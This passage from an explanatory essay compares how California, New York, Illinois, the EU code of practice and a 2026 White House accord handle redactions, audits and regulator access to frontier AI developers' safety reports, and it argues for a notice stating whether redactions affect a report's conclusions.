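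| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year who has access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

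The auditor then signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Because the audit covers the part of the act that contains the redaction clause, the auditor should check whether each cut was necessary and whether the notice describes it fairly. An auditor who compared the museum's two versions would notice an unmarked deletion. If the museum had published only a one-line summary, the auditor would have no fuller version to compare it with and would have to argue that the original record was "reasonably necessary" to check that the summary wasn't misleading. That argument seems sound, but a developer with something to hide might resist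 it.

The audit is also a compliance check, not a second red-team exercise. If a developer commits in its framework to one afternoon of testing and does that much, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied.

The developer also redacts the auditor's report. If the auditor objects to a cut, the developer might black out part of the objection, though it would need a permitted ground and would have to explain the redaction. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General receive the redacted copy, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access to the report. The act exempts "any unredacted version" held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. In a European bank's threat-led test, by contrast, the official in charge has a right to read everything.

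### What the European regulator receives

The European Union relies more on its regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security that the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The code is a voluntary way to meet binding obligations in the EU's AI Act, so a developer that doesn't follow it has to show that it complies in some other way.

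Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Kennedys, another law firm, says the developer must be able to show why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This is a heavier burden than California's, which requires a developer to summarize its assessments but not to persuade anyone that the risks are acceptable.

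The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. A Commission official who finds a model report suspiciously thin can therefore ask for more, whereas California's redaction clause gives no official that right. Outside evaluators are in a weaker position because the code is vague about their access. The public also gains nothing directly from a report to the AI Office, and would have to trust that officials had read it carefully.

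### Auditors under the White House accord

Some American developers may have auditors well before 2028. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement originally had no dates. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

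A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. It is unclear whether the companies will publish what their auditors find, or whether the auditors will see unredacted red-team reports. Until that is settled, the fact that a company has hired an auditor is weak evidence about any particular model. A penetration tester's letter of attestation is similar, but it at least gives the scope of the test.

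Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the voluntary accord binding. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act if the state has designated it. To be designated, the federal option must require audits that are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. Whether audits with private results would qualify depends on how strictly Illinois interprets those words.

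### Too much disclosure or too little

Developers worry that these laws expose their own secrets and other people's. Martinez, in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, so developers presumably can't redact what they send to the state. The trade-secret ground for redaction also covers only the developer's own secrets. A developer that has licensed data or testing methods under a confidentiality agreement might argue that some other law requires it to protect them, but it can't be sure how much that argument would let it redact, and it may breach the agreement by redacting too little or face a penalty for redacting too much.

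The museum's contract with its supplier, for example, may forbid it to publish test results. A contract is not a federal or state law, so the ban alone probably wouldn't justify blacking out the 6 in 40 figure. Martinez advises rewriting such agreements to expressly allow the disclosures the law requires. That would be sensible, and would remove a common excuse for withholding harmless numbers. The risk to secrets is also smaller than it first appears, because the public and the state mostly receive summaries that the developer writes itself.

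The opposite objection is that developers judge their own cuts. "Trade secrets" can be stretched to cover much that a competitor would like to know, and in California and New York no outsider has to agree that a redaction was necessary. In its voluntary reviews of Anthropic's redactions, METR also considered whether the reasons for secrecy outweighed the public's interest and whether the hidden text was material. The state laws require neither assessment. A developer could lawfully remove a fact that would change a reader's mind if it was a genuine trade secret and the remaining text wasn't misleading. The developer would have to describe the cut in its notice, but wouldn't have to say that the missing fact was important.

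This second objection seems stronger, since the laws already protect a developer's own secrets and do little to test its judgment. A modest amendment requiring each notice to state whether the missing passage affects the document's conclusions would help. The answer would rarely reveal anything dangerous, and the Attorney General could sue over a false one as a misleading statement.

The penalties are small for developers that meet the $500 million revenue threshold, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of their annual revenue. Enforcement also needs staff who understand the documents, and New York has begun preparing. Its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes, and the state has opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1.

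The footnotes in Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 each give a reason for one redaction, which is close to what California's clause describes. Anthropic had already marked its cuts in the 2025 report, before the law took effect, so the law does not fully explain the practice. METR suggested corrections to two of the stated reasons after reading the hidden passages, which a state official with only the published version could not have done.
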